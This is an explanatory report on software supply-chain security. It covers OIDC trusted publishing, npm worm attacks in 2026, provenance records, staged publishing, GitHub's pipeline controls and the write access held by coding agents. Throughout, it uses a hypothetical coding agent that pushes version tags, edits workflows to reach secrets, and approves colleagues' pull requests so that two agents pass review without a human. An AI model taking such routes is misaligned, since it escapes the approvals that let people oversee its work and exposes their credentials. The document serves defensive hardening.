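Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored registry token. It uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, later reported that more than 13,000 projects had adopted it. npm introduced it in July 2025.

A release job on GitHub Actions obtains its publishing credential in five steps:

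1. The job asks GitHub for an OIDC token and names the service that will receive it. GitHub provides one only if the workflow gives the job the "id-token" permission.
2. GitHub creates and signs the token. It lists the repository, the branch or tag, the commit, the workflow file and the event that started the run. If the job uses an environment, the token lists that too.
3. The job sends the token to the registry.
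4. The registry checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the name of the intended service. It then compares the details in the token with a rule that a maintainer has saved at the registry.
5. If they match, the registry issues a short-lived credential, and the job uses it to upload the package.

Private Packagist's *Trusted Publishing for artifact packages* describes the same exchange for a PHP package registry, where the credential also has a limited scope.

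The job cannot falsify these details, because GitHub fills them in and signs the token. But someone who can push controls many of them, since they choose the branch, the workflow's filename and the code that runs. The protection therefore depends on whether the rule includes a detail they can't choose.

One repository can also publish many packages. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers were concerned a single compromised workflow could obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository.

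Existing registry tokens remain a risk after a project adopts trusted publishing. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) describes how an attacker used a stolen npm token in March 2026 to publish malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package. The clearest warning sign was that those versions lacked the usual record of trusted publishing. If the example company switched to trusted publishing but left the old token in its secrets, the agent could still copy it.

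### What the registry's rule names

For a GitHub repository, npm requires the rule to name the owner, the repository and the workflow's filename. The rule can also name an environment (GitHub, 2025), but npm has no field for a branch. Some other services, including the large cloud providers, can check the branch directly.

Suppose the example company has deleted its npm token and set up trusted publishing. The table shows what someone with write access could still do under different rules, assuming the service supported each rule.

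| What the rule names | How someone with write access could publish |
|---|---|
| Repository | From any workflow on any branch |
| Repository and workflow filename | From a workflow with that filename on any branch, or by pushing a version tag |
| Repository, workflow filename and the main branch | Only through a change that a colleague has approved |
| Repository, workflow filename and an environment without rules | From any branch, because the workflow can name the environment |
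| Repository, workflow filename and an environment limited to main and version tags | By pushing a version tag, because the company doesn't restrict who can create one |

A rule that allows only the main branch would also block the company's current releases, because its release workflow runs on tags. The company would have to either publish from main or use an environment that accepts version tags and protect those tags.

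Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026) describes attacks in June 2026 in which a worm, a self-spreading program, used stolen GitHub credentials to push temporary branches. Each branch had a workflow with the same filename as the project's real release workflow. The repository and filename matched npm's minimum rule, so npm accepted the packages.

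Arrange Act Assert recommends naming an environment in the npm rule and, on GitHub, limiting that environment to main or to release tags. Both settings are needed because the attacker's workflow can use an environment that accepts every branch, or leave the environment out if the npm rule doesn't name it. The same campaign also pushed malicious code directly to some main branches, which these settings would not have stopped.

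npm also had a weakness in how it identified repositories. Until the first successful release under a new rule, it checked the repository's name and ignored the permanent ID in the OIDC token. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could claim the old name and publish the package without stealing any credential. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the company Bloom Security disclosed the problem to GitHub in June. Since October, a new rule expires unless the project publishes with it within 48 hours, and the first release ties the rule to the permanent ID.

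npm now also rejects OIDC tokens from jobs that started through pull_request_target or through a comment on an issue. Outsiders can cause both events, so a job that starts that way is a poor candidate for publishing.

### The same exchange with a cloud provider

Cloud providers accept OIDC tokens too. On AWS, a company creates a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use temporarily, and attaches a policy specifying which OIDC tokens AWS should accept for it. The policy usually checks the token's intended service and its "subject", a line of text that combines the repository with the job's environment. If the job doesn't use an environment, the subject usually includes the branch or tag instead. If the token matches, AWS issues credentials for the role that last an hour by default.

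The company in the example could replace its shared cloud key with a role that accepts only the repositories that deploy its services. The agent could then no longer reach the cloud account through the library. But if the role's policy accepted every repository in the organization, the agent would still have that access.

The branch matters here as well. Some companies' workflows signed in to AWS from Gheist's branches. If they used OIDC, the policies on their roles must have accepted side branches.

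An attacker who steals a publishing credential from a job can release a package, while one who steals a cloud credential can do whatever its role allows, such as reading a customer database. A short lifetime doesn't limit the harm if the attacker can create a longer-lasting credential before the first one expires, as the wfx-loot malware could.

### TanStack in May 2026

On May 11, 2026, an attacker took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. TanStack had already followed much of the usual advice. It used trusted publishing, kept no long-lived npm token, and every maintainer had 2FA, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*.

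Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45321* describes how the attacker began without a stolen credential, by opening a pull request from a fork. The pull request ran code in a pull_request_target workflow, and that code altered the repository's cache, where GitHub Actions keeps files such as downloaded packages for later runs to reuse. When TanStack's genuine release workflow loaded the altered files, the attacker's code gained access to the release job, took an OIDC token from the runner's memory and used it to publish.

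The attacker never changed the publishing workflow, so the repository and filename both matched the rule. According to saltdata, the attacker waited for a legitimate release run, so naming the branch in the rule would probably not have helped either. Anyone required to approve the job would also have seen an ordinary release.

According to devtake's summary of TanStack's postmortem, the malware broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step. The packages still reached npm because the attacker's code had uploaded them itself.

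TanStack learned of the attack from an outsider because it had no alerts of its own. The malicious files stayed available for hours because npm's rules prevented the maintainers from immediately removing versions that other packages depended on. By the next day, the malware had spread to at least 169 packages on npm and PyPI, across 373 versions, according to Borecraft (2026), citing counts from Aikido and Snyk. The affected packages included some from the automation company UiPath and the AI company Mistral.

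TanStack responded by clearing its caches, removing the unsafe workflow patterns and pinning its actions to commits. In June, GitHub made the cache read-only for runs that outsiders can trigger. Ose and Steindler say this change closes this common path to release credentials.

### The npm attack of August 2026

In the attack of August 4, 2026, the attacker controlled the GitHub account of Jared Wray and so did not need a flaw in a workflow. Wray maintained several small JavaScript packages that a large share of other projects install indirectly. The best known, keyv, had more than 150 million downloads a week. Cycode wrote that nobody had confirmed how the attacker took over the account.

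At 09:02 UTC, the attacker pushed a malicious commit directly to keyv's main branch. They then created a release on GitHub, which started the project's normal release workflow. By 09:35, npm had accepted version 6.0.0 through trusted publishing. The attacker did the same in two more of Wray's repositories, and by 10:28 they had published 11 malicious packages.

The attacker had studied how keyv made its releases. Wray used a setting stored outside the code to control which major version users would receive by default. An ordinary push could not change that setting, but it could change the release script that read it. Likhith found that the attacker edited the script so that a file in the repository took priority over the setting.

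npm began removing the packages at 10:39. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) found that eight of the 11, including keyv, were still the default version at 11:16, so the malicious keyv was available for at least 100 minutes. Likhith reports that npm had restored safe versions of all 11 by 18:10.

Most of the affected packages belonged to other people. The malware stole credentials wherever someone installed it and used them to publish infected versions of whatever packages the victim controlled. By 13:20, Likhith had counted 433 further packages in 2,201 versions, from more than a dozen organizations. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026), a government advisory from two days later, gives a lower figure, more than 1,300 versions, without explaining the difference.

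Neither figure measures how many computers ran the malware. Snyk found no verified public count of victims and warns that the download numbers overlap because the packages depend on one another. Likhith searched about 44,000 public pipeline runs that StepSecurity monitors and found one real project, Backstage, whose jobs had contacted the attacker's server. Backstage is a tool for building internal developer websites. Its affected jobs used no stored secrets, and Likhith found no evidence that the project had lost any credentials.

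The attacks continued after August 4. Plushcap (2026) summarizes a report of ten malicious versions of another npm package on August 28, all published through trusted publishing. In October, *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK* (Daws, 2026) reported that the August worm had infected a developer toolkit on npm.

### What a provenance record proves

When a project on GitHub Actions uses trusted publishing, npm normally attaches a provenance record to the package. The record is a signed statement of which repository, commit and workflow produced the package. npm doesn't attach one if the source repository is private.

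The record for keyv 6.0.0 accurately named Wray's repository, the tag v6.0.0, the real release workflow and the commit the attacker had pushed. It was therefore good evidence of how the package was built, but not of whether Wray wanted to release it. Likhith and Snyk both make this distinction.

Snyk makes a similar point about the "verified" badge that GitHub shows beside some commits. One of the attacker's commits to keyv had the badge, which showed that GitHub had signed the commit, but not that the maintainer had approved it.

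Provenance can still expose some attacks. The malicious axios versions stood out because they had no provenance record. The June packages had valid records, but a user who expected releases only from main could have noticed that these releases came from temporary branches. Such a check would not have caught the keyv attack, because the repository, workflow and tag all looked normal.

Users can therefore learn more by comparing the record's contents with how the project normally publishes than by only checking that a record exists. Likhith reports that the August malware could also generate provenance for the packages it published, which makes checking only for a record even less useful.

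Before the TanStack and keyv attacks, Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) argued that people expected too much of trusted publishing. A signed build process can't protect a project from someone who has deceived its maintainer.

### Staged publishing

npm introduced a way to ask the maintainer directly in May 2026. With GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a pipeline can upload a finished package to a queue instead of publishing it. Users can't install that version until a maintainer approves it with 2FA, either on npm's website or at the command line.

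The pipeline can still run unattended because npm doesn't require 2FA to queue a package. A maintainer can download the queued package and inspect it before deciding whether to publish it. Someone with write access to the repository can therefore still prepare a release, but that access is no longer enough to make it public.

The trusted publishing rule has to enforce this separation. InfoQ (2026) reports that maintainers can limit a rule to staging. If the rule also allows direct publishing, an attacker who controls the workflow can bypass the staging queue. An attacker could do the same with an old npm token that can publish directly, so the company in the example would also have to revoke its token.

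With those settings, the agent could still push a version tag and queue v1.4.1, but it could not release that version without a maintainer's second factor. The same settings would have held back TanStack's 84 versions and the first 11 packages in the August attack, unless a maintainer had approved them. They would not have helped in that attack's second wave wherever the malware had a token that could publish directly.

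Requiring a maintainer to approve each release protects users only as well as the maintainer inspects it. Snyk compared keyv 6.0.0 with the release candidate before it and found two new files and a changed package.json, which now ran one of those files during installation. A maintainer who made the same comparison would probably have noticed the changes, but one who approved the release simply because they were expecting it might have missed them.

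Maintainers of many packages will find it harder to review each one closely. npm is introducing batches that let a maintainer approve up to 100 staged packages with one 2FA check. It advises maintainers to review each package's name, version and publisher first, and to inspect the contents as needed. Batches make staging practical for large projects, but they also make it easier to approve a bad package among many good ones.

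### A second approval or a signing key

Staged publishing is optional, and it gives maintainers, many of them volunteers, another task for every release. Trusted publishing also takes work to set up. Maintainers must configure each npm package separately, which is likely to be a "huge hassle" for anyone with a lot of them (philna.sh, 2026).

InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* describes the debate that followed on the forum Hacker News, where a commenter called lrvick argued that npm should let authors sign packages with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. According to lrvick, npm has spent a decade rejecting proposals for this, even as an option.

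lrvick described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would have let lrvick send code to about 70,000 companies. npm now freezes important accounts for 72 hours after their email address changes, but lrvick thought this would have made no difference. Whoever bought the domain would not have had the author's signing key, so users who checked signatures could have rejected the package.

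Another commenter, acdha, replied that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates arrive after a delay. acdha added that a build system controlled by an attacker will sign the malicious package too. This is a strong objection to keeping a signing key in the pipeline, where a push could expose it along with the other secrets. It is much weaker against lrvick's proposal, in which authors keep the keys themselves.

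A third commenter, pimterry, defended combining trusted publishing with staged publishing. With both, an attacker would have to take over the workflow and then separately pass a maintainer's 2FA check, and the workflow would never hold a credential that could publish by itself.

A signing key that the author keeps elsewhere and a separate approval protect about equally well against someone who has only write access, because both require something that the repository and its pipeline don't contain. An attacker who takes over the maintainer's npm account, including its second factor, could approve a staged package but could not produce the author's signature.

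Signing is more burdensome, however. Maintainers would have to protect their keys and replace lost ones, and users' software would need a way to determine which key to expect for each package. InfoQ reports that npm declined on the grounds that signing would deter contributors. Staged publishing uses accounts and second factors that many maintainers already have, so more projects are likely to adopt it, although InfoQ describes its adoption so far as uneven.

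## Controls that separate pushing code from using secrets

Staged publishing can hold back a bad release, but by then the pipeline has run the pushed code and given it whatever secrets the job uses. To keep the database password or cloud key from someone who can push, the company in the example has to act earlier, in its GitHub settings. Most of the controls there are off until an administrator turns them on. Which ones a project can use depends on its GitHub plan and whether its repository is public.

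Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, traces much of the problem to early defaults that favoured ease of use. In February 2023, GitHub made the default GITHUB_TOKEN read-only, but only for new organizations and repositories. Houwing finds that many of the 2026 protections are also optional for existing organizations, while InfoQ stresses how many of that year's changes alter defaults.

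Both descriptions are fair, because GitHub's new defaults mostly restrict outsiders. Apart from the automatic hold on suspicious runs, they do little to restrict someone who can already push. For example, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) covers only events that people without write access can trigger, so a run started by a push can still save files to the cache.

### Required review and code owners

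The example company already requires a colleague's approval for changes to main. It could also add a code owners file, which lists the people responsible for particular files, and require their approval when those files change. This would be useful for the workflows directory, since Sharma observes that reviewers check workflow files much less closely than application code. Both controls are free for public repositories but require a paid plan for private ones.

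Required review would have blocked Megalodon's direct pushes to main branches. But pipelines still run code from side branches before anyone reviews it, and osipov.digital's *The Hard Truth* points out that a code owners file doesn't change this. Review therefore protects a secret only if jobs on unreviewed branches can't read it, and GitHub doesn't enforce this by default.

Early on, a workflow could approve a pull request, and Houwing notes that this satisfied a rule requiring approval. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but left workflow approvals enabled to avoid breaking existing workflows. If the example company never changed that setting, the agent could open a pull request and have a pipeline job approve it. A code owners rule would still require a listed person's approval for the files it covers.

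Jared Wray's account could push directly to keyv's main branch. A rule requiring a second reviewer is meant to prevent this, but it is of little use to the many small packages with only one active maintainer.

### Blocking pushes to workflow files

GitHub's push rules let an administrator block any push that changes a chosen path, such as the workflows directory. The rules apply to every branch, and the administrator can exempt particular people, teams or apps. *Protect the repository hosting your GitHub Action* (Houwing, 2026) recommends reviewed workflows alongside rulesets, which include push rules.

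A push rule blocks the direct route. GitHub rejects the commit that edits the workflow, so the edited version never runs. The rule applies whatever credential the pusher uses, including the SSH keys and deploy keys that appear to bypass the workflow permission.

The agent could still use the secrets indirectly, through a changed test, a version tag or a forgotten workflow on an old branch. The same is true of an agent whose token lacks the workflow permission.

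GitHub has offered push rules only for private and internal repositories on its paid plans. Open-source projects therefore have to rely on tokens without the workflow permission, or on limits to what a run can obtain. Companies that use push rules will probably have to exempt Dependabot, or whatever bot updates the action versions in their workflows.

### Environments with branch limits

An environment can restrict a secret to certain branches and tags. Suppose the company moves its npm token into an environment called "release", limits that environment to main, and deletes the repository secret. The agent can still push a side branch with a workflow that names the environment, but GitHub rejects the job before it receives the token. To get the token through main, the agent would need a colleague to approve its change. Without the branch limit, required review wouldn't protect the token,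 because a workflow on an unreviewed side branch could use it.

The details of the branch limit matter:

- If the company leaves a copy of the token in the repository's secrets, a side branch can simply use that copy.
- If the environment accepts every branch whose name begins with "release/", anyone who can create such a branch can use the token.
- GitHub also offers a "protected branches only" option, which lets in every branch if the repository has no protected ones.
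- To keep releasing from version tags, the company would have to let the environment accept them and also protect them, as with trusted publishing.

In December 2025, GitHub fixed a weakness in how these limits applied to pull requests. It had checked the rule against the pull request's source branch. It now checks the reference that the job runs on, which for an ordinary pull request is a temporary merge of the source and target branches. An environment that accepts only main therefore rejects jobs started by an ordinary pull request, even if the source branch is also named main.

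Branch limits don't suit the database password, because the company wants its tests to run on every side branch. They would suit the cloud key if the library's repository deployed anything. Since it doesn't, the company can remove that repository from the list of those that share the key, which is free and breaks nothing.

### Environments with required reviewers

An environment can also have required reviewers. When a job names the environment, GitHub notifies the reviewers, pauses the job and withholds the environment's secrets until one reviewer approves. Unlike code review, this check happens when the job is about to use the credential, so it also covers a release started by pushing a tag.

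Public repositories can use required reviewers on any current plan, but private repositories need GitHub Enterprise. On the cheaper Team plan, a private repository can still limit an environment to the main branch and require review for changes to main, so a colleague must approve code before it can use the environment's secrets. A post on osipov.digital concludes from the Enterprise requirement that an organization with more than one user can't safely keep production credentials in GitHub Actions on the Team plan. That goes too far, but the post is right that such an organization can't have a person approve each use of a credential. On the Free plan, a private repository has neither protected branches nor environments.

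By default, administrators can skip an environment's approval rule. osipov.digital notes that a company on Enterprise can turn this off.

### Workflow execution protections

By default, anyone who can push can start a workflow. On June 18, 2026, GitHub released a preview of controls on this, and it has since made them generally available. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*, dates the full release to September 17.

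GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes an allow list that an administrator writes. Its actor rules list the people, roles or apps that may start workflows, and its event rules list the permitted triggers, such as a push or a manual start. GitHub checks each run against these rules before it starts and blocks any that don't match. GitHub's stated aim is to let a project give a contributor write access "without granting them the ability to execute workflows".

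According to Smith, the September release also let a rule cover a single workflow file. It added reports on how rules are working and an API for managing them. The protections cover all public repositories but cover private ones only on some plans. An "evaluate" mode, which records what a rule would have blocked without blocking it, is an Enterprise Cloud feature.

As the example shows, the protection depends heavily on how a company writes these rules. Suppose only two maintainers can start workflows. The agent can then push any code without causing a workflow to run, which closes both the direct and indirect routes. But developers no longer get test results automatically when they push, because a maintainer has to start the tests. Unless the maintainer reads the change first, the pipeline still runs unreviewed code with the database password, only later.

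A milder version, which Smith describes for a deployment file, restricts the release workflow but leaves the test workflow open to every developer. The agent's version tag would then no longer start a release, but the agent could still add a request for the npm token to the test workflow and start it. So restricting one workflow file protects a credential only if the credential is also tied to that file or to a branch. The company could do this with a trusted publishing rule that names the release workflow, since the agent could no longer start a workflow with that name.

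Event rules have a similar weakness, because someone who can edit a workflow can also change its trigger. Prohibiting manual starts doesn't prevent the same commands from running on a push. GitHub suggests limiting manual starts to maintainers, which helps most when an existing deployment workflow can only be started manually.

### The default block on pull_request_target

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes a default policy, also set through this system, that blocks the trigger in public repositories without an existing event policy. Private and internal repositories are exempt, and projects that need the trigger can explicitly allow it. Smith reported that enforcement would begin on November 2, but GitHub later moved the date to December 2.

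The block makes it harder for outsiders to reach secrets, as they did at the start of the SpotBugs and TanStack attacks. It has little effect on the agent, because GitHub trusts runs started by a push as much as runs started by pull_request_target.

### Automatic holds on suspicious runs

The hold that stopped Gheist covers only public repositories on github.com. GitHub applies it automatically, and it is the only new default that directly restricts people who can push. A held run doesn't start until a collaborator with write access approves it in a logged-in web session.

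TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) points out that GitHub hasn't disclosed which signals it uses, where it sets the threshold, or how many harmless runs it expects to hold. Keeping the signals secret makes sense because attackers would adapt to them, but it also prevents maintainers from knowing how much protection they have.

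The hold seems to have done less against wfx-loot, whose malware ran in at least 1,806 repositories in November, more than three months after the holds began. Outside researchers mostly see public repositories, so GitHub probably let many of these runs through. Nobody has published how many it stopped, so the share that got through is unknown. wfx-loot sometimes hid its code in scripts that the pipeline already used, which may be harder to recognize than a new workflow that requests every secret.

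### Scoped secrets

In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub said it would let administrators tie a secret to a branch, an environment or a particular workflow, so that "modified or unexpected workflows won't receive credentials". Under this plan, a developer could still push and run an edited workflow, but the job would not receive the npm token.

The roadmap does not specify how GitHub would recognize a modified workflow. Checking the file's path would not be enough, because a side branch can hold an altered file at the same path, as the npm attacks of June 2026 showed. Adding a branch condition would solve that, and would also help against the indirect route, because a changed build script would have to reach main before the job could use the secret.

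Scoped secrets would also change how reusable workflows, which other workflows can call, get their secrets. The calling workflow now often passes along all its secrets, but GitHub plans to let a company attach a secret to the reusable workflow instead. The company in the example could then keep its deployment workflow and cloud key in one closely guarded place, and its other repositories could request a deployment without being able to read the key.

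Sharma describes a StepSecurity product that already does something similar. If someone changes a workflow on a side branch and the workflow uses secrets, StepSecurity cancels the run unless an authorized person has approved the change. Sharma says this would have prevented GhostAction's thefts, which is plausible given how those workflows arrived. But the policy covers changes to workflows, so it may not stop a changed test in a job that already receives a secret. Companies also have to install StepSecurity's app and trust another supplier with their pipeline.

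### The right to manage secrets

The roadmap also included a plan to remove secret management from the write role. Administrators would keep it, and organizations could give it to others through a custom role.

The change would prevent the agent from replacing the npm token, or from deleting it and breaking the next release. A job could still receive the token, so the agent could still use it through both the direct and indirect routes.

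Large companies can already divide some of these duties. GitHub's *Actions Fine Grained Permissions* (2024) let organizations on Enterprise Cloud delegate the management of secrets, runners and other pipeline settings without making someone an organization owner. GitHub (2025) then extended this to custom roles for individual repositories, including the management of environments. Because custom roles add abilities to a standard role, they let a company avoid making its pipeline staff full administrators but can't take secret management away from developers with the write role.

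### Limits on outbound network traffic

A network limit is meant to stop bad code from sending a secret anywhere, even if the code can read it. One way to restrict GitHub's own runners is to place them inside a company's private network on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so that the company's firewall rules apply (GitHub, 2024). This suits companies that already run such a network.

The roadmap included a simpler firewall built into GitHub's runners. It would sit outside the virtual machine, so code with full control of the runner could not turn it off. A company could specify which domains jobs may contact and what kinds of request they may send there. By July, Ose and Steindler reported that the firewall was in technical preview but only recorded traffic. They described blocking as future work.

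Other companies sell runners that already block connections. Namespace's *Protecting Your Workloads with Egress Filtering* recommends observing a pipeline's normal traffic, making an allow list from it, and blocking everything else, starting with the most valuable pipelines.

An allow list of domains would have stopped GhostAction's workflows from sending secrets to the attacker's server. It should also have blocked wfx-loot after its switch to Telegram. But it offers little protection against attacks like Gheist and Hades, which sent secrets out through GitHub, because jobs need access to GitHub. A release job also needs access to npm, so the list wouldn't stop an attacker from using the job to publish a package, which is what the attacker wants most.

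GitHub (2026) introduced a different network control on October 20, a "package firewall" that inspects the packages runners and coding agents download. Administrators can set it to reject very new releases or packages with known malware. It is in preview for Enterprise Cloud customers, who must configure each machine to use it. It reduces the chance that a pipeline installs someone else's malicious package, but it isn't designed to control code that a developer pushes.

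### What GitHub had shipped by December 2026

The roadmap gave its targets as numbers of months from March. The table converts them to calendar months.

| Roadmap item | Target for a preview | Target for general release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow execution protections | June to September | September | Preview on June 18, general release on September 17 |
| Workflow lock files | June to September | September | Preview on October 14, general release on October 28 |
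| Scoped secrets | June to September | September | No sign of a release |
| Removing secret management from the write role | No preview planned | June to September | No sign of a release |
| Outbound firewall on GitHub's runners | September to December | None given | Technical preview by July, recording traffic only |

GitHub met its dates for execution protections but missed those for lock files by about a month. It also changed the design of lock files, which the roadmap had placed inside each workflow, and had Dependabot update them automatically.

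Scoped secrets and the secrets permission appear to be late. The releases in GitHub's list of recent Actions changes include execution protections but neither of these features. Scoped secrets would do more than anything else on the roadmap to separate pushing code from using credentials. Until they arrive, the closest built-in substitute is an environment restricted to specific branches.

### Who counts as a second person

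Several of these controls depend on someone's approval. The approval adds protection only if the person or program that pushed the code can't also give it.

A held run protects fairly well against someone who has stolen an access token or SSH key alone, because approving the run requires a logged-in web session. But infostealers commonly copy browser cookies as well as tokens, and a stolen cookie can let an attacker take over a session. GitHub requires the approver to be a collaborator with write access, but doesn't say that it must be someone other than the person who pushed. If GitHub accepts the same account, an attacker could get both the token to push and the session to approve from one infected laptop.

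Environment approvals are weaker against a stolen token, because reviewers can also give them through GitHub's API. By default, a required reviewer can approve a run that they started themselves. If the developer in the example is a reviewer for the release environment, the agent could use the developer's login to push a tag and then approve the release, and GitHub would record an approval from a required reviewer. With the "prevent self-review" setting on, GitHub refuses an approval from the account that started the run, so the company needs another reviewer.

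GitHub doesn't let anyone approve their own pull request. Since the agent uses the developer's account, neither of them can approve the agent's work, and a colleague has to review it. If the agent had its own account, the developer could approve its pull request unless another rule prevented it, and the company would have to decide whether the person who requested the work is independent enough to review it.

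An agent that uses its developer's login can't approve that developer's pull requests, but it can approve a colleague's if its token has the repo scope. GitHub will count this as the developer's approval. If the colleague's changes also came from an agent using the colleague's login, the two agents could satisfy the review rule without any person reading the code.

Execution protections have the same limitation. GitHub lists apps and its own agent, Copilot, as actors that a rule can name, so a company can restrict an agent that has a separate identity. The agent in the example doesn't have one, so a company can't use an actor rule to restrict it without also restricting its developer.

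An attacker with two users' tokens, as Gheist's attacker had in some organizations, could get around a rule that a second person must approve changes by opening a pull request with one token and approving it with the other. Staged publishing is harder to defeat this way because it requires a second factor at npm.

### Delay, fatigue, broken automation and cost

Each approval makes someone wait. A company that releases once a month will hardly notice, but one that deploys twenty times a day will either keep a reviewer constantly available or start looking for exceptions. The delay is worst when the release fixes an urgent security problem.

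Frequent requests also make reviewers careless. TechRepublic advises maintainers to check who started a held run, what changed in the workflows directory, which permissions the run requests, and whether it uses unfamiliar code. It also warns them not to approve unclear cases just to clear the queue. This advice is sensible if holds are rare, but volunteers are unlikely to follow it for long if GitHub often holds harmless runs. Without a published false-positive rate, it's hard to know how often that happens.

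Restrictions can also stop legitimate work. Houwing warns that some of the new protections are breaking changes. GitHub ran its pull_request_target policy in evaluate mode before enforcing it, so that projects could find the workflows it would block. Administrators need Enterprise Cloud to test their own rules this way, so smaller organizations may discover a mistake only when a release fails.

Plan pricing matters most for private repositories, which need the most expensive plan to use required reviewers and don't get the automatic hold. Public repositories get more of these controls for free but can't use push rules.

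Limiting which branches can use secrets can help even when a project trusts everyone with write access, because someone else may get hold of a trusted person's token. In GhostAction, attackers used the accounts of maintainers whom their projects had every reason to trust, and a branch limit would have helped those projects. There is still a reasonable argument for leaving the settings alone if, for example, three people own a project and each of them may publish it. Separating their duties adds work and removes no authority that anyone objects to. osipov.digital accepts ungated secrets for a solo developer on similar grounds.

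LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use these tools. That is truer of actions and packages, where one careless project can harm thousands of others, than of secrets. A company that restricts its npm token to certain branches protects that token whatever anyone else does.

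### The controls compared

| Control | Link it cuts | Remaining exposure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required review and code owners | From a push to main | Runs from side branches and tags | Available but off by default; private repositories need a paid plan |
| Push rule on workflow files | From a push to an edited workflow | The indirect route, old workflows and version tags | Available but off by default; private and internal repositories on paid plans |
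| Environment with a branch limit | From a side branch to the secret | Changes that reach an allowed branch or tag; copies of the secret stored elsewhere | Available but off by default; private repositories need a paid plan |
| Environment with required reviewers | From a started job to the secret | Careless approval, and self-approval unless the project prevents it | Available but off by default; private repositories need Enterprise |
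| Workflow execution protections | From a push to a run | Any workflow the pusher may still start; agents that share a login | Generally available but off by default; private repositories on some plans |
| Default block on pull_request_target | From an outsider's pull request to secrets | Everything that someone with write access can do | On by default in public repositories without their own event policy, with enforcement set for December 2 |
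| Automatic hold | From a suspicious push to a run | Runs that GitHub doesn't flag; hijacked web sessions | On by default, in public repositories on github.com only |
| Scoped secrets | From an unapproved workflow or branch to the secret | Changed scripts in jobs that may use the secret | Planned, with no sign of a release |
| Removing secret management from the write role | From write access to replacing or deleting secrets | Jobs can still read secrets | Planned, with no sign of a release |
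| Outbound network limits | From a stolen secret to an outside server | Theft through GitHub itself; publishing from the job | GitHub's own firewall only records traffic; Azure networks and other companies' runners can block it |

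## How coding agents hold write access, and how it goes wrong

GitHub's controls apply to accounts and credentials, so their effect on a coding agent depends on whose credentials it uses. On a laptop, an agent usually uses the developer's login, as in the example. A hosted agent runs on its vendor's servers and may push through an app that has its own identity. A project can also run an agent inside a pipeline job, where it uses the job's token and secrets.

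GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is hosted. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run on a laptop or in the cloud. Claude Code Action runs Claude Code in a pipeline job, and GitHub Agentic Workflows can run any of several agents in one. The table shows their default settings.

| Agent | Branches it can push to | Changes to workflow files | Whether its pushes start workflows without approval | Secrets those runs receive |
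|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent with the developer's login | Any branch or tag the developer can push | Usually possible | Yes | Any that the workflow requests |
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch | Possible | No | Unclear |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Any branch that GitHub's rules allow, but no tags | Possible if its GitHub credential allows them | Yes | Any that the workflow requests |
| Codex in the cloud | Any that its GitHub permissions and the repository's rules allow | Possible if its GitHub permissions allow them | Yes | Any that the workflow requests |
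| Claude Code Action | Normally a new branch, though its token isn't limited to one | Its app has the permission but may not use it | Yes, unless it uses GITHUB_TOKEN | Any that the workflow requests |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A new branch for each pull request, through a separate job | Blocked | No | Those of an ordinary run, once someone approves it |

The Codex row is based on GitHub's general rules for apps and user tokens, because the OpenAI controls described below apply inside the agent's container, not on GitHub.

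### An agent that uses the developer's login

GitHub can't distinguish the agent in the example from the developer using it, so any limits on the agent alone have to be set on the laptop. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, asks for permission before each action and works only in the current directory. OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox that restricts where its commands can write files and whether they can use the network. It also has an approval policy that determines when it must ask the developer before continuing.

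Rules can make exceptions for particular commands. For example, in its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows commands that only view or list pull requests. Its administrators also enforce some requirements that users can't override.

These limits can stop a push, but they do little to control what it does. Once the developer approves the push command, or adds a rule that always allows it, GitHub receives an ordinary push from the developer's account. The approval prompt looks much the same whether the commit fixes a typo or changes the release workflow. A directory limit doesn't help either, because the workflow files are in the project directory and take effect on another machine.

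### Copilot's single branch

Copilot cloud agent, previously called the coding agent, has its own identity, which GitHub uses to restrict it. If someone asks Copilot to work on an existing pull request, it can push only to that pull request's branch. Otherwise it gets a new branch and can push only there. It can't run `git push` itself, and it can't approve or merge a pull request. GitHub also prevents the person who requested the work from approving it, so someone else must approve it if the repository requires approval.

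By default, Copilot's pushes don't start workflows until someone with write access approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project. It also introduces a setting that lets administrators turn off the approval, because waiting for a person delays the test results Copilot needs to check its work.

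Copilot can evidently change workflow files, since GitHub tells reviewers to watch especially for such changes before approving a run. GitHub also warns that, without the approval step, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its Actions secrets.

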